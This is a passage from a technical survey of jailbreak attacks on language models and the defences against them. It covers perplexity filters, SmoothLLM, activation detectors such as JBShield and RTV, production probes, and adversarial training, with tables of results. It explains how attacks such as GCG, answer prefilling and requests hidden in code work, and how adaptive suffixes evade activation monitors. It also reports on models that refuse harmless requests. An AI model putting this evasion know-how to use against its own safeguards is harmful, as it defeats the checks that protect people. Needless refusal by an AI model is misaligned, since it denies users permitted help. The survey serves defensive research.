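Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component that nobody can extract from a real model. They then sampled text from the copy and gave it to the original chat model, which began to behave badly too after a few sentences.

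The theorem requires more than a finite probability of the behaviour, although the abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour that has one. A model gives almost every sentence some tiny probability without necessarily containing a component that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the theorem applies to an actual model only if the parts of its mixture meet the other two conditions. The scores also cover only the next sentence, so a model might begin badly and then recover.

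The theorem also fits role-play or a long series of bad examples better than it fits a GCG suffix, because its prompts are samples of bad behaviour. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so gibberish that is very unlikely under $P_-$ could still work if it were far more unlikely under $P_+$. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect that such strings exist or that a gradient search would find them.

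*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether every possible output of a network has some input that produces it. If each building block can produce every possible output, so can the whole network. But that input is made of vectors, which, as with soft prompts, may not correspond to any string of tokens.

### What transfer between models reveals

If classifiers learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, attacks on one should work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their mislabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original classifier.

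Superposition can explain transfer too, because the data affect how a network arranges its features. Features that often occur together tend to get directions that interfere little. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starts when the inputs were independent. When correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. Under Wolf and colleagues' account, two models trained on similar text might retain similar bad components, though the theorem covers only one model at a time. If attacks instead exploited accidents in untrained regions, they should hardly transfer at all.

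Evil twins and the unreadable texts of Duan and colleagues often work on models they weren't optimized on, while many suffixes don't. A single string can also contain both tokens that help only on the attacked model and tokens that work on others. When Wallace and colleagues deleted tokens from their reading-comprehension triggers, success always fell on the model they had attacked, but it sometimes rose on another. One shortened trigger's success rate rose from 49.7% to 72.9% on a model that the search had never used. The deleted tokens had apparently been tuned to the first model, and the rest exploited something both had learned.

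But shared data can't be the only factor. Chang and colleagues' separately pretrained models differed in their weaknesses to jailbreaks almost as much when they shared training data as when they did not.

The four explanations are largely compatible. Stevinson and colleagues note that inputs exploiting interference will usually lie outside the normal data, because normal data don't activate features in those combinations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to fragile features. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This is less surprising given that the attacks were typically several times as large as a weak feature's maximum value.

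The remaining disagreement is over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the changes an attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the output. Their toy task can't settle this because every input is real evidence for some class, so the task contains no fragile patterns.

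### Whether better training could remove the weakness

If the cause is fragile patterns, developers can change the training data. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that spreading trigger words evenly across the labels and retraining helped a model unlearn its reliance on them, but this requires knowing the triggers. Filtering out fragile patterns in general, which has been tried on images, has worked less well. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a classifier trained on filtered images withstood only 2.0% of fairly strong attacks because it learned new fragile features. Adversarial training, which uses attacked examples, raised the figure to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

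Superposition would predict this loss of capability, since a network that represents fewer features can do less. Gorton and Lewis regard the trade-off as unavoidable if superposition is the main cause. It may be milder in practice, because their adversarially trained networks were often more robust than the amount of superposition in them would suggest, so the arrangement of the features matters too. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not alter that class's inputs. Protecting a few important directions might reduce capability much less than removing all overlap, though nobody has shown this for refusal.

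Accidents in untrained regions look easier to reduce. Training can make a model's behaviour less erratic between training examples, even though no one can train on $10^{100}$ strings. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose performance hardly changes when they are slightly disturbed. Among successful weak attacks, the share scoring below 0.01 on their scale fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, but the shared fragile features remained as easy to manipulate.

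Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, making bad behaviour rarer only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. Safety training may even undermine itself by making the bad component easier to distinguish even as it becomes rarer. Their rough estimate of $\beta$ was five times higher in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the version without safety training. Developers could escape the theorem's limit by training the model until the behaviour is completely removed, or by controlling the model's activations while it runs, which the proof does not cover.

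## Detecting adversarial prompts from text or activations

Developers who can't train a model to resist adversarial prompts can still try to detect them. The first detectors for GCG suffixes, from 2023, used only the text of the prompt. Some relied on how unnatural the suffixes are, and others on how easily small edits stop them from working.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

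$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold. GCG strings score high because almost every token is unlikely to follow the one before it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a 2023 measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

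When a short adversarial suffix follows a long request, averaging over the whole prompt can hide the suffix's high perplexity. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3, for a perplexity of about 20, and 20 suffix tokens have an average of 9, for a perplexity of about 8,100. The average over the whole prompt is 4.2, so its perplexity is only about 67. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately.

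Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter on five chat models. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the plain one missed about 1% on one model and none on the others. But the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

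They also changed GCG to favour fluent text, but the attack became much less effective before it could reliably pass the windowed filter. This was a limit of the search methods of the time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports a later search that got past such a filter on Llama 2 7B, a model with strong safety training.

Readable attacks evade perplexity filters without being optimised to do so, because fluent prose has low perplexity even when the request is harmful. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a perplexity filter was the strongest defence against GCG but failed completely against the readable prompts that PAIR generates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same difference between unreadable and readable attacks on Google's models.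 Pratap and colleagues tried 100 readable jailbreaks from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and the perplexity filter detected none of the attacks in 3,000 tests.

In *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a filter did catch one readable attack, flagging 95% of harmful requests translated into Zulu. It would probably have flagged innocent questions in Zulu too, since the model that scores the text was trained on little Zulu.

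### Random changes and a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) exploited the suffixes' fragility. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could reduce both success rates to below 1%.

A defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. It makes several copies, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A classifier then judges whether each reply is harmful. The majority decides, and the user receives one of the replies from the winning side. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the defence succeeds with an odd number $N$ of copies is

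$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Majority voting over altered copies of a prompt helps only when a single alteration usually breaks the attack. If each copy has a probability $\alpha = 0.8$ of breaking it, a majority of five copies will do so 94% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this falls to 16%, which is worse than the 30% from using a single altered copy.

Robey and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed, and never fails before that. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic and replaces it with a probabilistic one fitted to attack success measured only on models with seven billion parameters.

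SmoothLLM gave some protection against readable attacks, cutting PAIR's success by 60% relative to undefended models, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. But each copy of the prompt requires another run of the model, and the noise also makes responses to honest requests worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To reduce this damage, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced character noise with changes that preserve meaning.

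In the 2026 tests by Pratap and colleagues, character noise made readable jailbreaks more successful. These prompts contain no fragile string for the noise to break, and the noise may weaken refusals as glitch tokens do. Perplexity filters and character noise are therefore still reasonable protection against crude GCG suffixes, but neither is a general defence against jailbreaks.

### Harm and jailbreak concepts

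A model's activations may reveal an attack that looks normal as text. Probes can separate optimized prompts from natural ones, but detecting readable attacks requires a signal related to harm or to the attack itself. JBShield checks for one signal of each kind.

It starts with 30 harmless requests, 30 harmful ones and 30 examples of the attack it has to detect. At a chosen layer, it takes the activation at the last token of each prompt, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones at random, and subtracts. The single direction that accounts for most of these differences is the harm concept, $v_h$. Doing the same with attack prompts and plain harmful requests, usually at another layer, gives the jailbreak concept, $v_j$. JBShield flags a new prompt $x$ if

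$$\cos\big(e(x) - \bar e_{\text{harmless}},\, v_h\big) \ge T_h \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(e(x) - \bar e_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\big) \ge T_j$$

where $e(x)$ is the prompt's activation at the relevant layer, $\bar e$ is the average activation for each kind of request, and $T_h$ and $T_j$ are thresholds. A plainly worded harmful request should pass only the first test, and the model can be left to refuse it. A role-play prompt with innocent content should pass only the second.

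JBShield detected jailbreak prompts with an average accuracy of 95% across nine attacks and five models. When it flags a prompt, a second component strengthens the harm concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak concept. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

The names of the two concepts are less well supported than these scores. When Zhang and colleagues converted the directions into words, the harm concept usually gave words such as "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak concept for PAIR gave "yes" and "sure". For GCG on Mistral 7B, however, the jailbreak concept gave fragments with no clear connection to compliance. In another test, the team replaced the harmful request in 850 AutoDAN prompts with something harmless and kept the readable surrounding text, which should have made the harm concept disappear. It stayed above the threshold in 692 of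 the prompts on Mistral 7B and 686 on Vicuna 13B, so the "harm" direction in those two models must have been responding largely to the surrounding text. On each of the other three models, it stayed above the threshold in fewer than 80 prompts.

### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield flags a prompt only when its harm score and jailbreak score are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a version of GCG that suppresses both refusal and the harm score. On Llama 3 8B it produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 53.4% of these got a harmful answer without being flagged. Zhang and colleagues had reported 0% for their own adaptive version of GCG on the same model. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every new suffix, so those that evaded detection did so by lowering the harm score. Recalibrating JBShield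 with 10 to 50 examples left the attack's success rate between 44% and 64%, so the weakness comes from the rule rather than from one particular choice of thresholds.

Suffixes that only suppressed refusal did much worse. About 93% of them still activated the harm concept, and just 6 of 98 succeeded undetected. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. It also explains why the attack on JBShield needed a second goal.

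Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction in three layers at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, it learns where each group normally falls. It needs no examples of attacks. For a new prompt with measurements $f$, it computes the distance to each group,

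$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average and $\Sigma$ describes how its measurements vary together. If the prompt is far from both groups, RTV flags it. Dividing by the normal variation matters because a small deviation can be more suspicious than a large one. Take two unrelated measurements with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02. A deviation of 0.1 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

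The suffixes that defeated JBShield fell between the two groups, and RTV caught all 164 of them with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded on 7% of requests, and the search took 13 times as many steps as the search against JBShield.

They attribute this resistance to a conflict between suppressing refusal and resembling a harmless prompt. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B, which lowered activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. The two goals may not conflict much, and the resistance could instead come from the difficulty of searching for a prompt that matches 15 measurements at once. If so, a better search method might succeed more often. In general, adaptive attacks can cause activation monitors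 to classify harmful runs as benign.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

JBShield is given examples of each attack in advance and RTV is given none, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the examples help. All figures below are for Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | JBShield, with examples of the attack | RTV, with no attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
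| Jailbreaks collected online | 91% | 96% |
| Five other attacks | 97–100% | 100% |
| GCG aimed at JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

The examples helped most with AutoDAN and PAIR, whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts. JBShield also did better than RTV on ordinary GCG. RTV did about as well or better on the other standard attacks, but each attack had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The comparison also favours JBShield, because it must be told which kind of attack to detect.

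Zhang and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks more directly on Mistral 7B by calibrating JBShield on one attack and testing it on another. Accuracy was usually above 84%. The exception was Puzzler, which gives the model indirect clues instead of stating the request. With Puzzler, accuracy was still about 75%, but the F1 score fell below 0.2. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct, and they attribute the low score to false alarms.

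Adding examples of every new attack may not solve the problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four activation-based detectors on 12 families of jailbreaks. They found that replacing some of a detector's comparison examples could make it catch more jailbreaks from one family but fewer from another.

### Skipping suspicious layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used detection to decide which layers of the model to skip. They recorded every layer's activations on jailbreak and benign prompts, compressed them into 20 components, and trained a small classifier for each layer. For a new prompt, the method skips any layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7. Like suppressing attention hijacking, skipping layers changes the model's computation without retraining it.

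The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention modules stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 benign answers intact. Many of the successful jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona and repeated the instruction throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that the influence of some attacks is spread over many layers, so no single layer stands out enough to be skipped.

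The tests used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety behaviour already removed, so that existing refusals wouldn't inflate the result. The bypass therefore probably worked by damaging the computation, since there was no suppressed refusal for it to restore, and the researchers counted garbled or cut-off replies as successful defences. They give no success rate for the same jailbreaks without the bypass, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. The jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training examples and included no GCG suffixes, so the result is promising for familiar, handwritten attacks but provides little evidence about optimized ones.

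### When attacks are rare

Disrupting 6 of 100 benign prompts may be too many for a public chatbot, because nearly all the prompts it receives are benign. Suppose a million prompts include 100 attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts. It would catch 99 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Raising detection to 100% would catch just one more attack, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce false alarms to about 500.

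False-alarm rates measured in the laboratory can also be far lower than those in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions, then ran them on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the benign prompts, depending on the model. A rate of 27% would mean about 270,000 false alarms in the example. Setting the threshold on real user prompts brought the rate down but revealed that the detectors mostly missed whole families of attack.

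A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks when few false alarms are allowed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. If every attack scores higher than exactly 95% of benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms catches none of the attacks. RTV has a milder form of this problem. Its AUROC against the attack on JBShield is 0.99, but its detection rate falls from 100% to 81% when the permitted false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1%.

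### Probes on production traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for detecting rare attacks. A linear probe reads the activations of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout every exchange. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to some extra computation instead of an unnecessary refusal.

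The probe scores each token, so a single odd token could block a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training. For example, one token scoring 8 and fifteen scoring −2 average about −1.4, which counts as harmless. They also weight the training loss towards the tokens that look most harmful, so that the probe isn't penalized for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

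The probe checks the reply as well as the prompt, so an attacker who disguises the request must also keep the answer from looking harmful as the model writes it. *HARC* found that the harmfulness signal returned during the reply, and an outside monitor could still act on it then.

In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An earlier version refused 0.38%. The new system added about 40 times less computation than one of its predecessors, which ran a single large classifier on every exchange. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a low flag rate is easier to achieve than it would be for harmful requests in general.

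Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. This is much stronger evidence than a score on a fixed set of prompts, because the testers could adjust their attacks as they went. But they worked through an interface and couldn't compute gradients through the model or the probe, as GCG would.

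Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a set of real user conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The exchanges all came from testers whose work was not in the training data, but different testers often try similar tricks, so this test is easier than one that uses a kind of attack the probe has never encountered.

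## Training models to withstand internal disruption

Detectors leave a model's weights alone. Adversarial training changes the weights by attacking the model while it trains and rewarding it for refusing anyway. If $\delta$ is the attacker's change to a harmful request $x$, and $y$ is a refusal, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\Big]$$

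The inner maximum is a search for the worst attack, which takes a lot of computation. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that R2D2, a method that trains against GCG suffixes, needs 2,566 forward passes per training step, compared with one for ordinary training. The search could be unnecessary if different attacks change the model's activations in the same way, because researchers could then make that change directly during training.

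### Suppressing refusal during training

Yu's team claims that different kinds of attack all suppress the refusal direction. They tested successful attacks made with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each kind of attack, they averaged the shift it caused in the activations at the end of the user's turn. All four average shifts pointed away from refusal much more than chance would predict. The cosine similarities were still well below 1, so the attacks also changed the activations in other ways.

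The researchers then reversed the suppression. While a model processed a successful attack, they reset its activations along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, which is good evidence that the suppression helps them succeed. The intervention hardly changed scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation, so it didn't make the models refuse everything. This is a little surprising, because Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the same direction. The experiment lacked a control that changed the activations by the same amount along a different direction.

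To replace a search, the direction should be close to the worst possible disturbance. Yu and colleagues compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But this is a weak test, because almost none of the random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will have much to do with refusal. Comparing the direction with a vector found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

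Their method, ReFAT, trains on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. Every four steps, it takes 32 requests of each kind and recomputes the refusal direction in each layer. For about half of the harmful requests, it removes the direction from roughly the last three-quarters of the layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. The remaining harmful requests and all the harmless ones pass through the model normally. If $H(x)$ stands for the normal activations, $\tilde H(x)$ for those without the refusal direction, and $q = 0.5$ for the chance of removal, the loss is

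$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\,q\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde H(x)) + (1-q)\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

To lower the first term, the model has to base its refusals on something besides the current refusal direction. Recomputing the direction keeps the model from moving the same signal to a slightly different direction. However, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced a related method, DeepRefusal, found that a direction recomputed during training was very unstable, and used one computed beforehand. After training, the ReFAT model runs with no direction removed.

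The table gives the mean attack success rate over the three models. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the direction. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses gradients to find harmful changes to the input embeddings and requires no knowledge of how the model represents refusal.

| Attack | Original models | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 77.2% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 16.8% |
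| GCG | 50.7% | 46.8% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| PAIR | 46.0% | 34.0% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| AutoDAN | 30.8% | 21.1% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Handwritten templates | 35.4% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

ReFAT's advantage is biggest against the direction removal it trained on. It also protects against GCG and the readable attacks, but these are somewhat related to its training because Yu and colleagues had found that they suppress the same direction. The team didn't test any attack designed specifically to defeat ReFAT. The GCG prompts that still worked often made the model switch to another language or to slang, unlike the plain English requests that had defined the direction.

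ReFAT adds little computation. Each step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, no model lost more than 0.7 points. The models also still answered 88% to 98% of the harmless but risky-sounding questions in XSTest, so needless refusals looked rare. But the training data included 150 other XSTest questions, so this result probably underestimates how often the models refuse needlessly.

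### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also disturbs the model's activations, but it searches for the disturbance with gradients. In the targeted version, from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), each request comes with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$. The search looks for a small change to the residual stream $h(x)$ that makes the harmful answer likely:

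$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid h(x) + \delta)$$

The model is then trained to give the harmless answer with $\delta^*$ in place. The search may find weaknesses in directions that no one has identified, which ReFAT can't do. But the search needs about as many passes through the model as CAT.

Yu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained with LAT. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to this model, compared with 13% for the ReFAT model and 27% for the original model. PAIR succeeded on 21%, compared with 12% for the ReFAT model. But removing the refusal direction still worked on 45% of requests, not much less than the 53% for the original model. Removing that direction is a large disturbance, and training against many small ones had given the model little protection from it.

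Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, offer a possible reason. They expected an earlier, untargeted form of LAT to spread refusal over more directions in Llama 2 7B, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. When they subtracted the activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 17% of harmful requests and the original 20%. The margins of error overlap, so LAT may not have made the model worse, but it clearly didn't help. A model trained against disturbances to its input embeddings still refused 38%.

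*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) tries to spread the refusal signal by training models to give longer refusals with more varied content, without disturbing the activations during training.

### Circuit breakers

ReFAT and LAT both teach a model to refuse under pressure. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead tried to make the model unable to continue a harmful answer. (Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG.) Their training set contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and ordinary conversations for the model to preserve. If $h_{\text{old}}$ is an activation in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ the same activation in the model being trained, the two losses are

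$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert_2$$

The first loss pushes activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones. For instance, changing $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ would be enough, because the dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$. Later layers can't use the new activations to continue the harmful answer, so the model tends to refuse or produce incoherent text. The second loss keeps activations for ordinary text where they were.

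The attacks closest to this training start the harmful answer for the model or alter its activations directly. In Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of starting the answer from 84.9% to 3.3%, and of altering activations from 91.2% to 8.7%. Success rates also fell for attacks that change only the request, from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG, from 18.7% to 7.5% for PAIR, and from 19.3% to 3.5% for translating the request. General ability declined by less than 1%, but the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

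Because the training targets harmful answers, developers need to anticipate the kinds of harm but not how an attacker will obtain the answers. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained category.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened one of the original tests of circuit breakers, an attack that optimizes input embeddings. Its success rate rose from 9.6% to 100% on the Llama model and from 15.7% to 100% on the Mistral model, which suggests that the original low rates mainly reflected a weak attack. The stronger attack was equally successful on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence gave no measurable protection against it. Like other soft prompts, the attack is mostly a threat to open models.

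### Safety training that stops after a few words

Attacks that supply the opening of an answer work so well because ordinary safety training has its main effect on the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

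Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.8 once that token is written, for a total of 0.4. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the total falls to 0.0008 and the model looks safe. But if anything gets the first token written, the model will still complete the answer with a probability of 0.8.

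Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training, using harmful answers to 330 requests. Safety training changed the models' predictions far more at the first few tokens of these answers than at later ones. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

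This pattern follows from how developers train models. People who write example answers don't write ones that start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

The remedy is to train models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. They further trained Llama 2 7B on a mix of these examples and ordinary conversations, leaving out the harmful part half of the time so that the refusal came immediately.

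| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varying how the model samples its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The team didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests that sound risky.

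The training nearly eliminated the problem it targeted but only halved GCG's success on these requests. Although GCG aims for an agreeable opening, the knockout tests by Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that a suffix does more than change the first words, so a model that can recover from a bad opening may still be influenced by the suffix. Qi and colleagues tested no attack designed to defeat the new training.

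*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages can also extend safety further into the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The models were also better at resisting when the opening of the answer was supplied for them.

Models may already have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could recognize the harm from the model's activations at those tokens, and it could do so more easily as the answer grew longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Models with shallow safety training thus seem to represent the harm in what they are writing but fail to act on it.

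### Newer tests by other researchers

A defence's developers usually choose the attacks for its first evaluation. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several of these defences on Llama 3 8B with a different selection of five attacks, and counted a request as broken if any one of them succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Many random variations | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack |
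|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |

All three defences still did well against GCG and PAIR, which had been in their original evaluations, but they failed against prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model can start from a harmful answer and fill in text that might plausibly have come before it. The resulting prompts are fairly natural and often work on several models, so a defence against small disturbances around a fixed set of requests may not cover them. Two of the defences also made the model answer fewer harmless questions. The original model answered 66% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the CAT and LAT versions answered 46% and 44%. The version with circuit breakers answered 67%, although its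 training data included XSTest.

The team's own method, DAT, adds diffusion-generated prompts to CAT. It cut the any-attack rate to 36%, but this doesn't test DAT on unfamiliar attacks, because the training used the same kind of prompt. Training on the prompts without disturbing the embeddings was more informative. It cut the success rate of diffusion prompts to 23%, but random variations still succeeded 88% of the time, so the two kinds of training protected against different weaknesses.

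*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) retested ReFAT, targeted LAT and DeepRefusal on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the mean over the three models. The attack columns show harmfulness scores, where lower is better, and the last column shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the models refused. In TAP, as in PAIR, a second model rewrites the request.

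| Training | GCG | TAP | Translated requests | Requests hidden in code | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 47.7 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 23.9 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 7.1 | 14.9 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT | 6.9 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 16.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 5.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 18.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 12.1% |

ReFAT still protects against GCG, but its needless refusals look much worse than in the original paper, tripling on average. None of the three older methods helped much when the attacker hid the request in computer code. *HARC* had found that this disguise suppresses a model's harmfulness signal as well as its refusal signal. If so, learning to refuse without the refusal direction wouldn't help, because the harmfulness signal would be suppressed too.

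Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to a lack of variety in training. Their method searches for 64 disturbances at once and rewards them for having large and different effects on a deeper layer. If $c_k$ is the average effect of disturbance $k$ and $C$ is the matrix with these effects as its columns, the search maximizes the nuclear norm of $C$, which satisfies

$$\lVert C \rVert_* \le \sum_k \lVert c_k \rVert_2$$

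The two sides are equal only if the effects are all perpendicular to each other. Two effects of length 1 give a norm of 2 if perpendicular and about 1.41 if identical. The search doesn't require a target answer or a refusal direction.

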